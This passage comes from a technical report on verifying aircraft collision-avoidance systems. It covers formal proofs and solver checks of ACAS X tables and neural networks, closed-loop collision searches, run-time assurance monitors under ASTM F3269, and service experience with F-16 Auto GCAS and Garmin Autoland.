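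- Vt − (V − v)²/(2a), from then on

The intruder is in the safe region if it is more than 100 feet below this path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A pilot who climbs faster only increases the separation.

Suppose both aircraft are flying level towards each other, 8,000 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second. After 9.4 seconds they are within 500 feet horizontally, and the climb has gained about 196 feet. The order is safe if the intruder is at the same altitude or up to 95 feet above. If the aircraft start 4,000 feet apart, the climb gains only 71 feet in the 4.4 seconds available, so the order is safe only if the intruder is already about 30 feet below.

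If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the first case becomes the second, even if the aircraft stays level during the delay. Jeannin and colleagues made the more pessimistic assumption that the pilot could accelerate in the wrong direction during that time.

They proved the result with KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for hybrid systems, which are models that combine continuous motion with sudden decisions. In the model, the system keeps its advisory or picks any other whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot then chooses any compliant acceleration, the aircraft fly on, and the cycle repeats. The loop invariant is that the intruder stays in the safe region of the current advisory. The proof therefore covers every permitted sequence of advisories and every way of complying with them, which no number of simulations could do.

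Jeannin and colleagues described each region in two ways. The first description refers to every moment of the encounter, which suits a proof. The second is a list of inequalities that a computer can check quickly against a table. They proved that the two descriptions are equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) revisits the simplest version of the theorem and notes that the result for the inequalities follows easily from the result for the first description.

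*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original work took hundreds of hours of human effort. The paper presents a method that derives such inequalities automatically.

Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem assuming that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and that the intruder never changes its vertical speed. The 2021 work on games relaxed this by letting the intruder's pilot make independent choices, which might interfere with the avoidance manoeuvre.

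### Comparing the ACAS X tables with the safe regions

Jeannin and colleagues examined run 13, a development version whose tables stored scores for about 648 billion combinations of altitude difference, speeds, distance, direction and previous advisory. They checked the tables' choices against the safe regions, which took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers with 48 cores each. They repeated the check for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration.

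A counterexample was a state in which the table's advisory failed the condition but another available advisory would have met it. The first comparison was limited to about 196 billion states with no earlier advisory and found around 15 billion counterexamples.

The designers of ACAS X regarded many of these as false alarms. Early in an encounter, the system often stays silent or issues a mild advisory such as "do not climb" to avoid disturbing the pilot, then issues a stronger one if the danger grows. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker condition, calling an advisory "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe.

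| Result, across the 16 combinations | The advisory must be safe by itself | A later advisory may correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 32 to 899 million |
| States in which no advisory meets the condition | 10.4 to 13.5 billion | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

These counts do not measure how often ACAS X fails. Each grid point counts once, however rarely aircraft reach it, and the grid includes states where the two aircraft are already in the same place. The conditions are also conservative, so an advisory can fail them without leading to a collision.

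In one case, the aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two are closing at 200 feet per second. If both keep their vertical speeds, the aircraft climbs through the intruder's altitude early and passes more than 500 feet above it. The table instead advises "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after gaining about 70 feet, and 20 seconds after the advisory the intruder has descended to within about 30 feet of the aircraft's altitude. Unless a later advisory corrects it, the advice causes a near collision. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was correcting it.

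A second case fails even the weaker condition. The intruder starts 300 feet above the other aircraft and descends at 3,000 feet per minute, while the lower aircraft descends at 2,000. The table's instruction to the lower aircraft is to maintain its descent. The strongest descent that ACAS X can order afterwards is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder keeps gaining on it from above. They close horizontally at only 90 feet per second and therefore spend about seven seconds within the danger distance. An order to climb would have let the intruder pass below.

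Jeannin and colleagues passed such cases to the developers as test encounters. They describe the comparison as a thorough test of the tables and do not claim to have verified them. The comparison assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and it covered only the stored points, whereas ACAS X interpolates between them in flight.

### How a solver checks a neural network

A neural network is a formula, so an SMT solver can search for an input that breaks a requirement, even though the network has no stored entries to compare with a safe region. The search is difficult because of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the step that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A ReLU is active when the sum it receives is positive and inactive when the sum is negative.

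A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the method. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.2. A quick estimate takes each neuron separately. Neither can exceed 1, so y is at most 2, which does not settle the matter because the estimate ignores the fact that both neurons cannot reach 1 at once. The solver then splits the problem into cases:

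| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible x | Output | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

Within each case the network is a straight-line formula, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. That maximum is at most 1.2 in every case, so the requirement holds for every x in the range, including the infinitely many values that nobody tested. If the requirement had been y ≤ 0.8, checking the first case would have produced a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

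Two neurons give four cases, and n neurons give up to 2ⁿ, so a network with 300 neurons can give up to about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network probably does not exist.

Their solver, Reluplex, usually avoids checking most of the cases. It starts with trial values that may break the rule for some neurons and repairs these one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs fail. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, each with 300 neurons. They proved, for instance, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. For certain inputs, they also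 proved that small changes do not alter the advisory.

A later solver, Marabou, exposed a fault in a different network. Cofer, Liu and Osipychev studied a Boeing collision avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises the study. When the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns away from the intruder, as the engineers expected. But when an oncoming intruder is exactly at the minimum distance, the network does not turn away. Random tests would be unlikely to include that exact distance, but a solver routinely checks the edges of the range.

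Scale still limits verification in 2026. Christensen and colleagues write that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, which in practice restricts it to limited regions of the input space. They cite a 2023 comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which found no tool that was both scalable and complete, meaning able to settle every question eventually. In his slides, Cofer describes the networks that process camera images as huge and expects them to remain a problem at the highest assurance levels.

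Collision avoidance networks have stayed small. Those that Christensen and colleagues trained in 2026 have 300 or 500 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in 2017. The number of separate queries needed for a complete check is a greater difficulty than network size. If the full range of ACAS Xu situations were divided into 1.2 billion cells and a solver took one second for each, the check would take 38 years on a single computer and about two weeks on a thousand.

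### Why correct single decisions can still end in a collision

The properties above concern one decision at a time, so a network can satisfy them in every situation and still let two aircraft collide. For example, a network may be required to command a turn whenever an oncoming intruder is within five degrees of straight ahead. A faulty network could turn left at three degrees per second for one second, then right for one second, and keep alternating. Each command would satisfy the requirement, but at 400 feet per second the aircraft would move only about 10 feet sideways each second. After 20 seconds it would be about 210 feet from its original line, too little to avoid a near collision, whereas a steady left turn would have moved it about 3,800 feet.

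Ruling out such failures means analysing the closed loop, in which each command changes the situation that the network sees next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the same family of prototype networks that Katz and colleagues had studied. They worked backwards from collisions:

1. They divided all near collisions into cells by position, heading, speed and previous command. The coarsest division had 1,267,200 cells.
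2. For each cell, they calculated exactly where the aircraft would have been one second earlier under a given command.
3. They rounded each earlier situation to the nearest point on a grid and ran the network there. If it gave a different command, the aircraft could not have come that way, and they discarded the situation.
4. They repeated the last two steps. If no earlier situations remained, the cell was safe. If the path led back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, they had found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.
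5. They replayed that encounter on the original network without rounding. If it ended safely, they used a finer grid.

This method only has to run the network, so the network's structure does not matter. Bak and Tran assumed easy conditions, with perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They still found near collisions when using the original network, usually in less than a minute.

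In one of these encounters, the aircraft is already moving away from the path of a faster intruder behind it, but the network turns it back into that path. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the command switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees, which is the same direction but a very different input to the network. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes errors in their own networks, and suggest using the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs instead.

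Many of the failures combined a slow aircraft with a fast intruder, but the difference in speed does not excuse them. An intruder that starts 10 miles away at 1,200 feet per second takes about 50 seconds to arrive. Even at 100 feet per second, the slow aircraft can fly 5,000 feet in that time, ten times the distance it needs.

Random simulation under the same assumptions found far less. Batches of 1.5 million equal-altitude encounters produced an average of 17 near collisions per batch. When the aircraft also had to lose their vertical separation at the right moment, the average was 0.07. In 150 million equal-altitude encounters, no failure involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second.

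Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounding has no near collisions when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cells. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found another failure in the original network. The proof has little practical use because the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds only up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second.

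It also checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so a near collision could start and end between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

The aircraft's software could include the rounding, so that the proof applies to the system that flies. With the two speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. An earlier proof for HCAS, the open-source stand-in for ACAS Xu, took 227 hours of processor time with the same speeds and smaller networks, although that method can also allow for sensor errors and slow pilots.

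### Pairing a network with a table of its errors

If the aim is to reproduce a table, a developer can compare the network with every entry and make a list of the entries where they disagree, storing the table's answer for each. This design is called a Safety Net. In flight, the software issues the stored advisory if the current situation is on the list, and otherwise runs the network. A poor network makes the list longer, but the combined system still gives the table's answer at every point the developer compared.

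Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version from 2021, in which Damour and others divided the situations into continuous boxes bounded by the table's grid points. They first used a fast approximate tool to try to prove that the network could give only advisories consistent with the table throughout a box. They then ran Reluplex and another solver on the undecided boxes and added any box still without a proof to the list of errors. The study covered 304,000 boxes in a restricted case, with both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second.

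In the German Aerospace Center's 2026 version, Christensen and colleagues replaced the solvers by running the networks for HCAS and its vertical counterpart, VCAS, at every grid point and comparing their advisories with the table's. HCAS uses 40 small networks, each checked at 53,792 points, and VCAS uses nine, each checked at 4,053,465. Sizes for the 2026 version are in mebibytes (MiB), which are about 5 percent larger than megabytes.

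| | 2021 version, two designs | HCAS, 2026 | VCAS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the table | 304,000 boxes | 2.15 million points | 36.5 million points |
| Network agrees with the table | 95.4% and 95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 122 and 218 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error list | 162 and 39 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The agreement rates come from different systems and kinds of comparison, so they do not show that one method is better. In the 2026 study, VCAS has by far the larger list of errors, with more than 800,000, because its error rate is 2.23 percent over 36.5 million points.

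Training took about 77 hours for HCAS and 269 for VCAS on a workstation. The developers test each network on the whole table it learned from, which breaks the usual rule of testing on unseen data, because the network only has to memorise that finite table. The best networks had three to five hidden layers with 50 to 100 neurons each. They did better when they learned only which advisory was best than when they learned every score.

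On a desktop processor, a decision took an average of 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, while ACAS X has one second for each decision. A flight computer would be slower, and the worst case could take longer than the average, but the margin is very large.

The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their Safety Nets, which take 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, with the 4,096 MiB they estimate a table-based ACAS X needs, but the HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller than that. Their design returns only an advisory, and only for grid points, so a plain list with one byte per point could replace it. The list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues expect a more compact format to reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, which would be smaller than the list.

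### Between the grid points

A sweep establishes what the system does at the grid points, but an aircraft is almost always between them. Christensen and colleagues' design rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, so the sweep also establishes what the system does everywhere else. The original tables instead interpolate the scores of neighbouring points, which can give a different advisory.

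Suppose the grid has points at distances of 13,000 and 15,000 feet, with these invented scores, where higher is better:

| Distance (feet) | Score for a turn | Score for "clear of conflict" | Best advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | −2 | −6 | Turn |
| 15,000 | −2 | −1 | Clear of conflict |

At 14,200 feet, interpolation gives −2 for the turn and −3 for "clear of conflict", so the original method advises a turn. The Safety Net rounds to the nearest grid point, 15,000 feet, and returns "clear of conflict". As the intruder approaches, the original method switches to the turn at 14,600 feet and the Safety Net at 14,000. With the aircraft closing at 400 feet per second, the Safety Net advises the turn 1.5 seconds later than the original method. The sweep would still show complete agreement, because the two methods match at both grid points.

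The real HCAS grid is much coarser at long range. Its last three distances are 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet, and it stores directions at intervals of nine degrees. At 40,000 feet, rounding the direction can misplace the intruder by more than 3,000 feet. The 2021 version avoided this problem by proving agreement throughout each box, but it needed more solver time and covered a narrower range of situations. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

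A sweep of the full ACAS Xu standard would also need a larger grid. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second and covers distances up to 56,000 feet, while the standard requires speeds up to 600 knots and distances of about 85,000 feet. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full grid would have 1.2 billion points for each network, roughly four orders of magnitude more than HCAS. For ACAS Xa, they estimate 130 million points, about one and a half orders of magnitude more than VCAS.

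At 20 microseconds per point, one desktop processor could sweep 40 networks of that size in about 11 days, so computing time would probably not be the obstacle. Memory is a bigger concern. If 0.35 percent of the points were still wrong, and each took 13 bytes in the proposed compact format, the error lists would fill about 2.2 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of the flight management computer mentioned earlier.

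### A perfect copy of an imperfect table

Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the ground truth and call the combined system "provably correct" over the whole grid. The system is correct in the sense that it matches the table, but its advisories can still be bad. The run 13 table contained an advisory for a climbing aircraft to level off into the path of a descending intruder. A Safety Net built from that table would match it 100 percent and so issue the same advisory in the same state.

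The table is optimal only for the model used to compute it. If that model assumes pilots react faster than they really do, some advisories can come too late even if every entry is optimal in the model. Finding such errors requires a standard that does not come from the same model, such as the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues or a closed-loop search for collisions.

The cause of the failures Bak and Tran found is also unclear. They analysed the networks and not the table, so a given collision could come from a mistake in how the network copied the table or from a decision already in the table. An engineer could find out by replaying each encounter with the table. If the aircraft still collide, retraining the network to match the table more closely would not help.

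Disagreement with the table can be an improvement. In simulations by Julian and colleagues, the network mostly did better than its table, and the disagreement seems to have helped. Forcing the network to match every entry might have removed that benefit along with the errors.

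## Monitors, backup functions and service records

A network that matches its table at every grid point can still contain errors that nobody looked for, and most planners have no such table to be checked against. Run-time assurance lets an aircraft fly with a decision function that developers cannot fully verify. Trusted software monitors the function in flight and switches to a trusted backup when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. Developers concentrate their verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which can be much simpler than the decision function.

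*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the untrusted function can be a human pilot as well as a program. The monitor works the same way in both cases because it checks where a command would take the aircraft, regardless of why the command was given.

### When the backup has to take over

A monitor that waits until the aircraft breaks a limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. They therefore define a safe set, containing only the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. The untrusted function may stay in control only while the vehicle remains in that set.

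The Simplex architecture applies this rule with a plain switch. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and to later work by Sha, who described the idea as using simplicity to control complexity. At each time step, the untrusted function proposes a command and the monitor predicts the aircraft's next state if it obeys. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which in words is:

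- if the predicted state is in the safe set, send the proposed command
- otherwise, send the backup's command

Suppose an unmanned aircraft must stay at least 500 feet above flat ground. It is descending at w = 100 feet per second. The backup levels the aircraft off, but it takes d = 2 seconds to have any effect and then provides an upward acceleration of a = 8 feet per second squared. The recovery uses up this much height:

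wd + w²/(2a) = 200 + 625 = 825 feet

At this rate of descent, the safe set therefore starts at 500 + 825 = 1,325 feet. The monitor checks once a second, and the untrusted function keeps proposing to continue the descent:

| Height now (feet) | Height in one second | Lowest point if the backup took over then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 1,450 | 625 | Allow |
| 1,450 | 1,350 | 525 | Allow |
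| 1,350 | 1,250 | 425 | Switch to the backup now |

The backup takes over at 1,350 feet and levels the aircraft off at 525 feet. If the monitor had not switched to the backup until 500 feet, the aircraft would have hit the ground. The height at which the backup must take over also depends strongly on speed. At 200 feet per second, the aircraft loses 2,900 feet during the recovery.

For a flight over flat ground, an engineer can work out the safe set in advance. Over mountains, the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre against a terrain map at every step. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this is often the only practical method for a complicated aircraft, but that predictions further into the future are less accurate. The simulated manoeuvre also has to end in a condition that the aircraft can maintain, such as a holding circle in clear airspace, because an aeroplane cannot stop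 in flight as a car can on a road.

The designer must also choose when the untrusted function gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the aircraft is back in the safe set, it may immediately propose the same descent, and control will alternate between it and the backup. A latched design prevents this by keeping the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition, such as having a flight path clear of all terrain.

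### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, sets requirements for this architecture, mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM, an international standards organisation, published the first version in 2017. The standard adds an input manager, which checks data for errors, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, before the monitor or backup uses it.

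F3269 requires two boundaries. The system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one. The monitor switches to the backup at the inner one, the threshold. In the example above, the outer boundary is 500 feet and the threshold is 1,325 feet for that rate of descent. The backup should bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, but the system has still worked if the backup can only hold the aircraft between the two boundaries.

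The designer also has to calculate where the system provides protection. If D_M is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, and D_R is the set in which at least one backup can deal with it, the coverage is their overlap:

D = D_M ∩ D_R

Suppose the terrain map leaves out a mountain range and the backup works only above 90 knots. The aircraft may then use the untrusted function only away from those mountains and above 90 knots, even if the function works well outside those limits. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, say that developers must close any gap in coverage with another monitor or backup, or prohibit operation there.

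Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and backup need the same assurance level as the job the untrusted function does. If a planner's failure could be catastrophic, its monitor and backup have to meet level A. Run-time assurance therefore shifts most of the required evidence to simpler software without reducing the total, and it lets developers update the planner with less recertification. ASTM warns designers not to treat the architecture as a substitute for designing the untrusted function well.

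### A trial on a modified F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flight tests of a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. Guardrails has no abrupt switch. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The backup's weight λ is e^(−βh), where h measures how far inside the safe set the aircraft is and β is a setting. With β = 1, the backup has 5 percent of the control at h = 3, 61 percent at h = 0.5 and all of it at the boundary, where h = 0. The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees.

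In September 2024, the team flew 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, load factor (the g-force on the pilot) and the area where the aircraft could fly. In one test, the pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the edge of the permitted area and held it there while the pilot tried to roll towards the edge.

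Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100 percent, but their measurements show that the load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The guardrails kept the commanded load factor within the limits, but the aircraft overshot the command because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the simplified model assumed. Under F3269, crossing the outer boundary counts as a failure, so a designer would need to set the command limit somewhat below what the aircraft or pilot can tolerate. Singletary and colleagues also suggest such a margin.

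The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, and Guardrails intervened relatively far above the floor. A stronger backup would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

The trial shows that this kind of monitor can work on a fast jet with real sensors and controls, but it provides little evidence about how often the monitor would fail. Even if the 14 test points had been independent and representative, 14 successes would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of nearly one in five. The trial also did not include an AI pilot, which might give commands that no human pilot would.

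### Decisions that a monitor cannot judge

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states that a learned component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture prevents them from affecting safety. The architecture can do this only for surprises that the monitor can recognise and the backup can correct.

A safety monitor does not detect a poor decision that breaks no limit. In the diversion example, the planner could choose the 38-minute route to B over the 30-minute route to C. Both routes stay clear of terrain and closed airspace and leave some fuel, so the monitor would not intervene on either.

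Some poor decisions also become dangerous long before the aircraft breaches any ordinary limit. Suppose the aircraft in that example has 34 minutes of fuel and the planner sends it to P. It arrives after 13 minutes with 21 minutes of fuel left, well clear of the ground and of closed airspace. But the only permitted route from P to an airport takes 25 minutes. The aircraft left its safe set when it passed the last point from which it could still have turned towards C.

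To catch this mistake, the monitor would have to check at every step whether the aircraft can still reach an airport, which is the same search problem that the planner solves. A plan checker could make this manageable if the planner had to supply a route to an airport from the end of each leg. The monitor would then reject the leg to P because the planner could not supply a valid route from there. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors for self-driving cars mainly check for collisions and similar local dangers. Its framework evaluates whether the rest of the mission would still be possible within the remaining budget after a command.

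The approach also needs a backup that works. Schweiger and colleagues describe a simulation in which a learned function steered an aircraft along a taxiway centreline, while a monitor could let the aircraft continue, slow it or stop it. Stopping is a good backup on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. They also cite a report's conclusion that certified backup controllers will not be possible for every application.

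Some functions have to keep working after a fault. The German Aerospace Center designed an unmanned cargo aircraft whose monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it does not come down where people live. A passenger aircraft cannot end its flight this way. If a monitor rejects the planner's route after an engine failure, the backup still has to find somewhere to land. The backup might be a simple rule, such as flying to the nearest airport with a long runway, or a route that the crew stored before departure. Either would have to work with the damage, weather and closures of the day. If it handled all of those well, the aircraft might not need the complicated planner.

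Monitors can also conflict with each other. A terrain monitor might call for a climb while a traffic monitor calls for a descent. F3269 requires an arbitrator that always selects exactly one source of commands, but it does not specify the priorities. Nagarajan and colleagues say this problem needs more research.

Needless interventions are also a problem. Suppose an aircraft needs rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours and its monitor intervenes needlessly once in 1,000. Pilots will experience 100 needless interventions for each useful one, and they may reasonably start to ignore the system or switch it off. A lower threshold reduces needless interventions but leaves less room for error. In the terrain example, lowering the switching height by 100 feet gives the backup one second less to act.

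### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The longest operational record in these sources comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The pilot is the untrusted function in this system, because fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn or fly into the ground while concentrating on something else. DefenceTalk reports 34 ground collisions by US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

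Auto GCAS projects a recovery manoeuvre over a digital terrain map. If the projected path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is clear.

Hobbs and colleagues list the main requirements for an automatic collision avoidance system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because an automatic pull-up during air-to-air refuelling or landing could itself cause an accident. The system also does not intervene if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

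In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out what pilots would regard as a nuisance. The developers concluded that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could clear the ground. One pilot in a later study thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller margins for flying low.

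According to Air Combat Command, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in 103 test flights that ended in 2010. The system entered service in 2014 and was on more than 600 F-16s by 2016. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9 g, and the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the student's instructor shouted "recover" over the radio three times. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, an official Air Force account by Thuloweit, also describes a trainee from an allied country who survived losing consciousness in an F-16 with the system.

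The published totals differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so one total may be more recent. The Air Force Safety Center examines all the available data on each possible save before confirming it, which Asia Times reports can take up to three months. The system was still in use in 2026, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on its components in March.

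These saves are strong evidence that a monitor and a backup can prevent deaths, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed without the system. But the totals above cover only saves. AFRL says that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 collisions of this kind, and to check that figure an analyst would also need to know how many aircraft with a working system still hit the ground. To estimate the nuisance rate, the analyst would need a count of all interventions, and the system does record data on each one.

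### Airline experience with collision avoidance

Service experience can reveal a missing requirement, as the Überlingen collision did for TCAS. The system's behaviour in that collision would have passed a test based on the TCAS rules of the time. Service records can also improve the tests of the next system, as radar data did for the ACAS X encounter model, even if they do not establish a failure rate.

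In the simulations described earlier, ACAS Xa issued 52 percent fewer alerts than TCAS and had about 20 percent fewer near collisions. Flight hours can confirm the drop in alerts much sooner than the drop in near collisions. If a TCAS aircraft receives one alert per 1,000 flight hours, then after a million hours with each system an airline would expect about 1,000 alerts with TCAS and 480 with ACAS Xa, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

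Suppose that aircraft with TCAS have a near collision once in 10 million hours, and that aircraft with another system have 20 percent fewer. After 100 million hours with each system, the expected totals are ten and eight, and chance could easily produce a difference of two or even reverse it. An analyst would need nearly 2 billion hours with each system before a 20 percent difference would typically be distinguishable from chance. The two groups of aircraft would also have to fly in similar traffic, or the comparison would partly measure differences between their routes.

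### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Garmin's Autoland makes a bigger decision than either of these systems. If the pilot cannot fly, it selects an airport, flies there and lands. Autoland won the Collier Trophy for 2020 as "the world's first certified autonomous system" for this purpose, according to the award citation quoted in King Air Magazine.

Autoland is easier to justify than a planner that chooses the destination of every flight because it is a backup for the pilot. When nobody on board can fly, landing at a mediocre airport is far better than crashing. This argument doesn't apply if Autoland takes control from a pilot who could have landed safely, so the conditions that activate it need as much scrutiny as the landing.

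Autoland's first emergency use, on 20 December 2025, was closer to that second case. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated. According to The Air Current, a pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button, but it can also start by itself after sustained use of Emergency Descent Mode, which automatically takes the aircraft down when cabin pressure is too low. FLYING reports that the operator's chief executive said Autoland had activated automatically on this flight. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* adds that the pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged.

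Official sources have confirmed only part of the operator's account. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said that the pilot lost communication with air traffic control and that "an onboard emergency autoland system was activated", without saying who or what activated it. Garmin confirmed that this was the system's first use in an emergency. Aviation A2Z (2025) reported on 28 December that US authorities were reviewing the event and that the operator had contradicted early reports of an incapacitated crew.

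The flight shows that Autoland can complete its task in a real emergency in an older aircraft. The King Air dates from 1984, and Blackhawk Aerospace had installed the system ten months before the flight. Blackhawk said the landing moved the technology "from theoretical to proven", which is too strong for one event. Under the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods, an observer with no prior view who saw one success in one attempt would give the next attempt a two-thirds probability of success. The tests before certification justify more confidence than that, but the landing adds little to that confidence. A safe landing also does not show that the system chose the best airport.

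The event is more informative about how people use the system. Autoland is mainly meant to replace a pilot who cannot fly, but here two conscious pilots decided to let it continue. Developers who had tested only with an unconscious pilot would not have learned what a capable crew needs in that situation, such as a way to talk to controllers or change the destination without cancelling the landing.

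### Why flight hours say little about rare failures

Under the failure-free testing formula, supporting a claim of one failure in a billion flight hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. If 25,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year with the same software, they would fly 75 million hours a year and take 40 years to reach that total. The authorities would have to decide whether to approve the software before most of those hours were flown.

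Flight hours overstate how much relevant experience a diversion planner builds up. If an aircraft needs it once in 10,000 hours, the whole fleet provides only 7,500 diversions a year. Flights without a diversion show that the planner does not disturb other systems, but they do not test its decisions. Many of its mistakes would also go unrecorded. For example, a crew that lands safely after 38 minutes has no reason to report that another airport was eight minutes closer.

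A service record also applies to a particular version of the software in a particular use. Auto GCAS moved to the F-35 in 2019, according to AFRL, but the F-35 handles differently from the F-16, so saves on the F-16 cannot simply count as evidence of the system's reliability on the F-35. When ACAS X receives a new table, the unchanged code could keep its service record, but the new table, which determines the advisories, would start without one.

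Run-time assurance seems to avoid this problem, because the monitor and backup can stay the same when the function they supervise changes. Hobbs and colleagues say that developers do not have to repeat the safety verification after such a change. That holds if the backup works every time it takes over. If it sometimes fails, then

failures per hour = rescues needed per hour × probability that a rescue fails

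If the 1,670 successful pull-ups in the Auto GCAS tests were a representative sample, they would show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of a rescue failing is no more than about 0.0018. At that probability, a system could meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour only if the function needed rescuing no more than once in 1.8 million hours. If an update made the function need rescuing ten times as often, the system would fail ten times as often, even with the same monitor and backup. Hobbs and colleagues accept that developers still need some confidence in the function itself, and this calculation roughly indicates how much.

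## What regulators accept as evidence

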